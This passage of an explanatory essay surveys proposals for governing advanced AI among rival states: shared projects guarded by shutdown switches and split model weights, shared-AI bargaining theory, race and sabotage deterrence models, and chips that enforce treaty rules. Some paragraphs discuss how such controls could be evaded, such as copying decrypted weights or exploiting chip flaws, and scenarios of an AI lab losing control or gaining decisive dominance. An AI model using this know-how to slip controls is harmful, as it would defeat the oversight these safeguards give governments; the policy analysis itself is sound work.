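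The American data centres would be on US soil and guarded by Americans. If the chips stopped only on receiving a shutdown signal, the United States could keep them running by cutting the cable. A better design would require regular coded messages from several countries to keep the chips running, so that cutting the cable would shut them down. The United States would then have to disable the mechanism itself, and the allies would have to be confident that it could not do so quickly.

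MacAskill's other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody can use them unless six of the nine agree. He suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the method hides the decryption key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets one point on the line. One point does not reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require six holders, the designer uses a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine, so five holders who pool their points learn nothing about the key.

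The United States would need five allies to unlock the weights. Six allies could also unlock them without the United States, which the American government might find hard to accept.

Splitting protects a stored model better than one in use. To run the model, a computer has to work with the decrypted weights, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them. A secure enclave, a protected area of the processor, could make this harder, but the allies would have to trust the hardware. The United States would probably also have the engineers who trained the model and half the computing power, so if it could not unlock the old weights, it could start training new ones. The safeguard would then give the allies some months to respond, which would help only if they could still do something the United States feared.

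### China outside the founding group

China has much more to lose by staying out than the Soviet Union had in 1964, and much more ability to build a rival. If it stopped training advanced models, it would qualify for part of the 10% of shares set aside for countries in good standing. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get about 0.9% of all shares if every country qualified. That is close to the Soviet Union's 0.5% of the votes in Intelsat. China would also get restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

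China could buy more shares and become a member, but the draft treaty would let the founders refuse to admit it. Even if it joined and bought the whole 23%, the founders could outvote it on anything. It would have no switch, no part of the key and none of the project's data centres on its territory. The plan reserves these protections for American allies, who have less to fear from American power than China does.

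If China kept training its own models, the members would cut it off from all trade in AI. This would leave China worse off without a deal, which might persuade it to stop. It might equally convince China that the organisation was an alliance against it and that it should hurry. MacAskill thinks his plan carries more risk of a race or conflict with China than one led by the United Nations, but that a UN-led plan is less feasible. If the Chinese government believed AGI would decide the balance of power, 0.9% of the profits and an unenforceable promise would probably not be enough.

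Giving China a switch and a founder's vote would make the offer more credible, but it would also let the United States' main rival stop an American data centre. The plan avoids this by leaving China out, so it mainly addresses relations between the United States and its friends. That would still be useful if the greatest danger were an American government that used AGI to rule alone, which is one of MacAskill's main concerns.

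### Selling shares in a company

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different way to share AI. Under "open global investment", companies would build AGI within rules set by their host government, probably the American one, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies. The model allows for one leading company or several. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* estimates that it would take months to set up, compared with years for an AI version of Intelsat, and that existing AI companies would resist it less.

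Bostrom prefers it mainly because courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas a new treaty organisation would be untested. He also hopes to give powerful people a personal stake in keeping the deal. If American politicians and their wealthy supporters owned shares, they might oppose a government seizure. The rich would own more than the poor, but Bostrom argues that the benefits would still be spread more widely than under a project belonging entirely to the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

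Critics reply that even the American government may be unable to credibly promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom answers that investors still buy large amounts of American government debt, so they must expect the United States to honour its financial commitments. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that defaults on its debt will find it harder to borrow again, while one that seized a superintelligence might not need to borrow. The government could also seize only the foreigners' shares, which would give domestic shareholders less reason to object. To make a seizure harder, Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving foreign countries keys to shut-off switches, so his model needs some of the same safeguards as MacAskill's.

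Another critic, Wei Dai, objects that the model would reward investors and company leaders for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thinks moral criticism is a better response than punishing people financially for following today's incentives, though he would accept somewhat higher taxes. His reply does not remove the incentive, and shareholders who wanted higher profits might press a company to move faster than its managers thought safe.

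Foreign shareholders would get part of the profits and perhaps some votes, but the host government could still forbid sales to their countries or use the AI in its own armed forces. Bostrom accepts that China might therefore keep its own projects even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them, though he hopes it would pursue them with less urgency. His model requires fewer concessions than MacAskill's, since no country has to stop training its own systems, but it also does less to stop a race. Bostrom thinks that if the great powers became willing to close their own projects, they might do so in favour of an American company with foreign shareholders, but he concedes that China might find it easier to give way to an organisation run by governments.

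## A jointly owned AI whose owners disagree about the future

Intelsat's members all wanted their satellites to carry calls, but the owners of an advanced AI may want different things from it and may also disagree about what will happen. For example, one government might expect the next system to be easy to control while its partner expects the opposite. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked what policy a shared AI should follow when its principals (the parties it acts for) differ in these ways. A policy is a complete rule for what the AI does after anything it might observe.

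A poor policy can make sharing an AI unattractive. Critch (2017) warned in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a complicated negotiation over the policy also makes nations more likely to build rival systems.

### Why fixed weights are not enough

The obvious way to serve two principals is to give each a weight and add up their interests. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports this. Suppose a number, called utility, measures how good each outcome is for each principal, and both principals agree on how likely each outcome is under every policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Harsanyi showed that every such policy maximises the expected value of

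w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the two utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The principals would then only have to negotiate the weights.

Critch and Russell show that this fails when the principals hold different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks.

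An even split gives each of them 20. The robot could instead look at the cake and give all of it to whoever was right about the colour. Alice and Bob would then each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to the split.

No fixed weights would make the robot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if r is above two thirds, gives Bob everything if r is below one third, and otherwise splits the cake, whatever its colour. At exactly two thirds, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but Bob would still never get more than half.

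Critch and Russell's example has no outside option. If Alice and Bob could each build a separate robot and expected 25 from doing so, both would refuse the even split, and no other fixed division would satisfy them both. They would both still accept the bet, because each expects 27 from it. The bet beats this outside option only if each is more than 83% sure of the colour. If they were less than two thirds sure, it would be worse than the even split.

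### Weights that change with the evidence

Critch and Russell's main theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy for principals with different beliefs. Let o be everything the AI has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1 gave in advance to those observations, given what the AI did. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility that principal 1 would expect, after seeing o, if the AI now took action a. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the AI always chooses the action that maximises

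w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a]

The AI judges what is good for each principal by that principal's own beliefs. It also multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the AI has since observed.

A policy that is Pareto-optimal before the AI starts maximises a weighted sum of the two principals' expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. Each expected utility is an average over the AI's possible observations, weighted by how likely the principal thinks they are. What the AI does after observing o therefore matters to principal 1 in proportion to P₁(o), the probability principal 1 assigns to o, and to principal 2 in proportion to P₂(o). If the principals share the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal for every o, so the ratio of the principals' weights never changes and Harsanyi's formula applies.

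Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the robot sees a red cake. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake.

Milder disagreements have large effects if repeated. Suppose two countries start with equal weights, and the first gives each of the AI's experiments a 60% chance of success while the second gives it 30%. Each success doubles the first country's weight relative to the second's. After two successes, the first country has 80% of the weight, and after ten it has more than 99.9%.

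The calculation resembles Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a good prediction makes a theory more credible. Here it also gives the principal who made it more control over what the AI tries to achieve. A country that forecasts well would get more of what it wants, even if its wishes had nothing to do with its forecasts. Critch found this counterintuitive, but principals who refuse such a policy turn down a deal that both would have preferred at the time of signing.

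### Turning rival optimism into a deal

The theorem also helps when two sides are too optimistic about a race to accept any fixed split. Suppose that in the earlier race, with a prize of 100 and losses of 10 each, each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning and so expects to net 60.

Now suppose each side is optimistic because it thinks it has the better method of building AI. A joint project could test both methods early on, and each side is 90% sure that its own would do better. If they agreed to give the whole prize to the side whose method won, each would expect 90 from joining. Both would therefore find this deal attractive because of the same disagreement that ruled out a fixed split.

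Both sides would have to trust the test that settles their bet, and the result would have to come before either could take control of the AI alone. The winner must also survive to benefit. Critch gives the example of Alice, who expects the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse to appear tomorrow, and Bob, who doubts it. They agree that their machine will give Alice's values more priority if the Horsemen arrive. A government that fears an AI catastrophe would gain little from having more control afterwards, so it should bet on a warning sign instead, such as a model failing a safety test. The cautious government would then gain control when models fail and lose some to the confident government when they pass.

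### The principal who was wrong

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presents a small agent that follows the theorem. The agent moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach one square and believes every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach a different square and believes one move in five slips to a neighbouring square.

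In one run, every move succeeded. The agent first headed for principal 2's square, but after eight moves it turned and went to principal 1's. Principal 1 had been certain that all eight moves would succeed, while principal 2 had given this a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so principal 1's weight had grown about sixfold relative to principal 2's.

In another run, moves could slip, and the first one did. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A principal in such an arrangement should therefore avoid claiming certainty.

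Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point by running 100 simulations based on that principal's beliefs. In the run without slips, principal 2 stayed hopeful until the agent turned, and then principal 2's expected reward fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The experiment confirms the arithmetic in a very simple setting where neither principal could leave.

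In the cake example, Bob gets nothing once the robot sees the colour red. If he can still get 25 from a robot of his own, he will leave. Alice can foresee this, so the bet has the same commitment problem as the Baruch Plan. Critch and Russell note that the benefits depend on both principals remaining willing to honour the contract after the bets are settled.

Smaller bets would give the loser more reason to stay in the agreement. In the race example, suppose the winner of the test gets a share s of the prize and the loser gets 100 − s. Each side expects 0.9s + 0.1(100 − s), which equals its outside option of 60 when s is 62.5. The loser then gets 37.5. It will stay if, after the test, it believes its chance of winning a race is below 47.5%, because it would then expect less than 37.5 from racing. If the winner took everything, the loser would stay only if it believed that chance was below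 10%, as in the lottery for a prize that cannot be split.

The smaller bet is not Pareto-optimal in the model, because both sides would expect more from a larger one. But the model assumes that nobody leaves. If the parties can leave, the smaller bet may be the best deal that would last.

### Whether the principals report their beliefs honestly

The AI can only apply the rule if it knows what each principal believes. In a report published with the paper by Desai and colleagues (NeurIPS 2018), one referee thought the rule discouraged cheating because a principal whose model predicts well gains influence, but this is not always true.

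In the cake example, Bob could falsely report that he thinks red and green are equally likely. If the cake is green, he still has far more weight than Alice and gets all of it. If it is red, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob (64% and 36% of the total), so the robot splits the cake. Bob now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Alice expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18.

The table shows what each expects, by their true beliefs, if the starting weights are equal.

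| | Bob reports his true belief | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports her true belief | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each does better by reporting 50%, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both lie, they are back to the even split. With outside options of 25, they would then both prefer to build their own robots.

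The referee's argument is stronger when there are many observations. Suppose the robot sees ten cakes before it divides anything, and nine of them are green, as Bob would expect. An honest report would leave him with about forty times as much weight as a report of 50%. But a joint AI project might have only a few decisive tests, which would leave room for this kind of lie. Critch points out that principals could also exaggerate their outside options to get a higher starting weight.

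The theorem also assumes common knowledge of beliefs, meaning that each principal knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and they still disagree. Governments negotiating over AI would rarely meet this condition, because some of their beliefs would come from secret tests. In the cake example, if Bob is willing to bet heavily on green, Alice should wonder whether he has already seen the cake. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

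Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example of how much private information can matter. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and each puts the ball back without showing it to anyone. They then have to say whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so both answer "odd". An observer who knows how they reason can tell that both drew white, so the number is even. If they heard each other's answers, both would change their minds.

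Two governments that compared their evidence might similarly find that they had less to bet about, although comparing it could expose secrets, as inspections can.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin questioned whether deals like the cake bet deserve respect. Economists commonly assume that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin argued that this assumption is wrong when people agree only because they hold conflicting beliefs and want different things, which he called spurious unanimity.

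Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want it because they love that way of life and expect the bridge to change very little. Everybody wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about its effects. Mongin thinks an international organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give this unanimity no weight.

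The cake bet has the same structure. Alice and Bob want opposite results, hold opposite beliefs, and therefore choose the same policy. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives a more worrying example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Both sides in the race example also prefer racing to an even split, although they cannot both have a 70% chance of winning.

A neutral observer could judge these agreements by a single set of beliefs. An observer who thinks red and green are equally likely would value the cake bet at 15 for each person, which is less than the 20 from an even split. If separate robots would in fact deliver 25 each, Alice and Bob would be making a mistake by sharing one. In the race, an observer who gives each side an even chance expects 50 − 10 = 40 for each from racing and 50 for each from the deal based on a test, so this bet is a real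 improvement, even though the two sides sign it for incompatible reasons. Such bets are therefore most valuable when the parties find their outside options attractive only because they are too optimistic.

Mongin also discusses an impossibility theorem about a planner who tries to respect every unanimous preference while holding one coherent set of beliefs and values. Under fairly general conditions, the planner has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's values, and a stricter version of the requirement cannot be met at all. Critch and Russell's AI avoids the problem because it judges Alice's interests by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's. This is a drawback in a powerful system, because if Bob wrongly thinks a dangerous step is safe, the AI will count it as safe when it works out what is good for him, until the evidence corrects his belief or reduces his weight.

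Mongin considered respecting unanimity only when people agree about both probabilities and values, although he thought the urn example was a problem even for this rule. The rule would exclude the cake bet and leave an outsider with no reason to endorse most deals between rival states, since rivals usually disagree about something important. But his argument is about what should persuade an impartial judge, and two governments can sign an agreement without a judge's approval. The argument applies more strongly to their citizens, who may not share the beliefs their leaders are betting on.

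### Disagreement about what is fair

The theorem does not determine what the starting weights should be. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, but the neglected principal would never accept it. The starting weights therefore have to give both principals more than their outside options, and in most cases many different weights meet this condition.

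Strong disagreement about the facts can make the choice of starting weights less important. In the cake example, any starting weight for Alice between about 18% and 82% produces the same bet. Principals with similar beliefs have to decide what counts as a fair division, because the starting weights matter more. Another NeurIPS referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

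In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when separately trained agents follow different principles of fairness. In one of their games, two agents choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, picks Bach for its total of 5, while an egalitarian, who wants the worse-off agent to do as well as possible, picks Stravinsky because neither agent gets less than 2.

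A third principle, from the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two gains. The best choice is then to toss a coin between the two options, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone. Each principle is impartial between the agents, but if one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get zero.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on this game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma and two coin-collecting games. In the games with only one obvious way to cooperate, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse if they followed the same principle of fairness and much worse if they followed different ones. Some agents cooperated until they detected cheating, then punished it. In one coin game,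 these agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

The remedy was to let an agent accept more than one principle. When it detected that its partner was following a different but acceptable principle, it chose again from the principles it accepted. In one set of pairings, where 1 was the best possible score, a utilitarian agent scored 0.82 with another utilitarian and 0.12 with an inequality-averse agent. With an agent that accepted both principles, it scored 0.69.

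But flexibility can be exploited. If the first agent in the Bach and Stravinsky game accepts both principles and the second accepts only equality, they end up with Stravinsky, and the first gets 2 instead of 4. Each party therefore has a reason to appear stubborn, and if both are stubborn, they get nothing. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, treats different notions of fairness and incompatible beliefs as separate obstacles to cooperation, and argues that greater intelligence does not automatically overcome them. He recommends that agents keep punishments proportionate and settle for partial cooperation when they cannot agree on more.

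Stastny and colleagues used small neural networks, but today's language models have similar trouble. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that language-model agents bargain poorly when their positions are unequal, even though they can write contracts with each other.

A single shared AI avoids clashes between separate agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this advantage where several people's requests competed for the same resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the team achieved 30% if the agents could message each other and 7% if they could not. In larger teams, many agents never did anything.

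But the separate agents did much better when given priorities or clearer instructions. Teams serving four or eight people outperformed the single shared agent when an extra agent led the team and ranked jobs by value. In another setting, a medical clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a shared agent. These users were not rivals trying to deceive or overpower each other, so the results provide little evidence about trust. They suggest, however, that parties unwilling to share one AI could recover much of the practical benefit by keeping separate systems and agreeing on common procedures.

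## Two states in an AI race, and rules enforced by chips

Two states that keep separate AI systems can agree on common procedures, but either may still fear that the other will pull far ahead. Oscar Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that this fear could cause a war before anyone has built a superintelligence.

Delaney applies Fearon's two main explanations of war to AI. Each side has much private information, because satellites can show roughly how large a rival's data centres are but not which algorithms they run or what the resulting models can do. The uncertainty grows if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, though a few well-placed spies would reduce it.

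He considers the commitment problem more serious. He estimates that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning no other country could meaningfully resist it. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Nobody could then punish it for breaking a treaty, so a trailing state would have the same reason to fight early as the declining side in the Baruch Plan example.

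Delaney thinks that if the owner of a superintelligence could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone, they would much rather accept the superintelligence than risk a nuclear war. He suggests two speculative ways to make the guarantee believable. Better lie detectors might show whether leaders mean to keep their treaties, or developers might build a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rivals would still need a way to check how the developers had trained it.

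Some of Delaney's readers doubt that AI would give one state a decisive advantage. One put the chance below 10%, because almost none of the military abilities people imagine would reliably stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Another expects governments to see AI as a commercial product whose military uses spread slowly, as those of computers did. These estimates can determine whether a trailing state should strike. Suppose it would lose 30 by striking and 100 if its rival came to dominate it, and that a strike would certainly prevent this. It should then strike if it puts the chance of domination above 30%, so it would strike on Delaney's estimate but not on the first reader's.

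### The threat of sabotage

A trailing state could also damage its rival's AI project without starting a full war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that any major power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. The threatened state might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think such attacks are feasible because AI projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, laboratories with lax security and a fragile supply of chips.

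The threat of sabotage makes racing less attractive to both sides. In the earlier race for a prize of 100, A expected 50 and B expected 30. Suppose the two sides sabotage each other, and half the time neither project survives. A then expects 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20 from racing, and B expects 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10. The bargaining range for A's share widens from 50–70 to 20–90. A's expected payoff from racing falls by 30 and B's by only 20, so the threat hurts the leader more.

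Sabotage could also ease the commitment problem. In the Baruch Plan example, B refused to wait because its chance of winning would fall to 10%, but a deal became possible if that chance stayed at 15% or more. Remaining able to sabotage A's project might keep B's chance that high. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

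Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state would lose its AI project whether it obeyed the threat or suffered the attack. Suppose success is worth 100 and trying costs 10. If stopping leaves the state with nothing, it should try whenever its chance of escaping sabotage is above 10%. If stopping earns it a share worth 50, it should try only when that chance is above 60%. The threat therefore deters much better when it comes with a deal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think deterrence can lead to verified agreements, since governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason.

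Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the related objection that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a "recursion", meaning AI research that runs without human involvement, as the line a state must not cross. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty that would give the United States and China vetoes, worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would take months to years. Even then, it might be hard to tell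 when a state has crossed the line, because AI could take over research one task at a time.

Both sides cite American warnings that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja take the warnings as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise line, since nobody has tested how much damage would bring that response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the same warnings could deter China from sabotaging an American data centre, because Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. This seems to be the more serious problem for MAIM, since rivals may not believe a threat that would be disastrous to carry out.

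Hendrycks and Khoja respond to some comparisons with nuclear deterrence by saying that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A state would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded, so the state would not need weapons that could survive an attack, and fear of sabotage could deter states even if nobody knew who was responsible. They add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* still finds that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clear red line and a credible threat.

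*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to mutual deterrence, because it would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. But the paper warns that better security could eventually make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

### How a race uses up safety

A danger that everyone shares does not necessarily restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch. With probability π it disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth V, and otherwise the enemy retaliates and causes damage D. The strike pays only if V is greater than

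(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and the strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 for the strike to be worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. The threat of retaliation therefore protects both sides, and it protects them more when the retaliation would be more destructive.

Under the paper's assumptions, the loser of an AI race cannot retaliate against a winner that controls its AI system. If the winner loses control, both states suffer the resulting catastrophe. A state that holds back while its rival continues therefore gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to the catastrophe.

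Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how such a race leads teams to take fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

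If there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth at most 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster one percentage point more likely, for an expected loss of 0.005. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, so both take full precautions.

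Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and A is ahead by 0.3. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win with any level below 0.2, and would do so because it prefers even a small chance of success to losing. A therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where B could overtake it only by abandoning precautions altogether. A wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. A can take full precautions and still win only if it leads by at least 1.

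If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity and importance of skill | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
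| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about themselves or their rivals. Once teams know about themselves, also knowing about their rivals can raise or lower the risk. More competitors usually raise it. In the first row, having five teams instead of two increases the risk from zero to 60% when no team knows anything. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge.

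Their model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find they are close and cut safety sharply, or find they are far apart and compete less. The first effect outweighs the second only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own. The American bomb project shows how ignorance can drive a race. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

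Neither model includes an agreement, but both suggest that negotiating one could be dangerous. If two governments show each other how capable their systems are and the talks then fail, a close race could become more reckless than if they had not shared this information. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on limits first and then checking only whether each side keeps them.

### What the chips would do

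Building the check into the hardware is one way to verify limits without revealing much else. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added security processor, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could prove facts about the chip's past work, such as how much computing a training run used. It could also restrict what the chip does in future.

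In a verification-based agreement, the chips would only report how they were used. A government could break the rules at any time, but the others would soon know and would probably abandon the limits too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would also block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. Changing the rules would require a digital signature from every approving state, or at least a large majority. No government could suddenly release its own chips from the rules, which would partly solve the commitment problem. A country with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but its rivals would have time to react.

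The rules would need regular updates, and each version might expire after about three months so that nobody could keep using an old one. Either state could then blackmail the other by threatening not to sign the next version, because every chip could stop working without its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of states extend the existing rules. But a majority of two states is both of them, so either could still stop every chip. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre.

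Some states might want the power to halt a rival's AI development altogether. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each bloc disable many of the other's AI chips, which would give a trailing state something to bargain with. They call this a less explosive version of MAIM. A leading state would much prefer to promise only that its AI would not threaten other countries' security, for example by undermining their nuclear forces. But the trailing state might hesitate to accept this, because it could be too far behind to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

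Rivals would also have to trust the chip's design. People have long suspected that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a flaw in a chip's physical defences could be harder to spot. Each bloc could therefore supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also test finished chips at random. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

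In April 2025 the full system was still a proposal, though companies were already selling or developing security hardware with some of its functions. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra were designing security components that anyone could examine. Aarne and Petrie thought commercial designs would often be too weak for use between hostile governments, because manufacturers rush new chips to market and design them to resist less determined attackers.

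### When keeping the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a model of two states to work out when such an agreement would last. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one defects, the other finds out and the race resumes. Winning the race is worth W and losing is worth 0. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. Otherwise, the first state to defect wins with probability p. A state therefore expects W × (1 − d) × p from defecting first, and it keeps the agreement if this is less than 1.

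In their example, W is 1.5 and d is 10%, so a state gains by defecting only if p is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. The table uses these values and, for illustration, a 65% chance of winning for a state that defects first and an even chance for each state if both defect at once. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B keeps the agreement | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 1, 1 | 0.47, 0.88 |
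| A defects | 0.88, 0.47 | 0.68, 0.68 |

With these payoffs, the two states face a trust dilemma. If defecting first gave an 80% chance of winning, the defector would get 1.08 and the other state 0.27, and they would face a prisoner's dilemma instead.

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win (W). If W is 2, defection is the better choice once p is above 56%, so even a small head start would make defection tempting. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put W between 2 and 10. If W were 5, it would defect even without a head start unless it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 60%.

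Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If the loser kept something worth 0.3, the threshold for p in their example would fall from 74% to 68%.

The same condition determines whether a leader would sign at all. If W is 1.5 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it would join an equal agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Otherwise, the trailing state would have to offer better terms.

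Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable than rules enforced by the chips. If the chips only report, both states can respond to a violation at once, which keeps p close to 50%. Both would also have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could lead to a very fast and dangerous race. That prospect raises d, which gives each state another reason not to defect. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around them can race while its rival's chips remain locked, and it can refuse to sign the update that would free them. With W at 1.5, defection might be worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.72 under verification, compared with 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.15 for a state that had found a flaw in enforced rules. (The values of p and d here are illustrative.)

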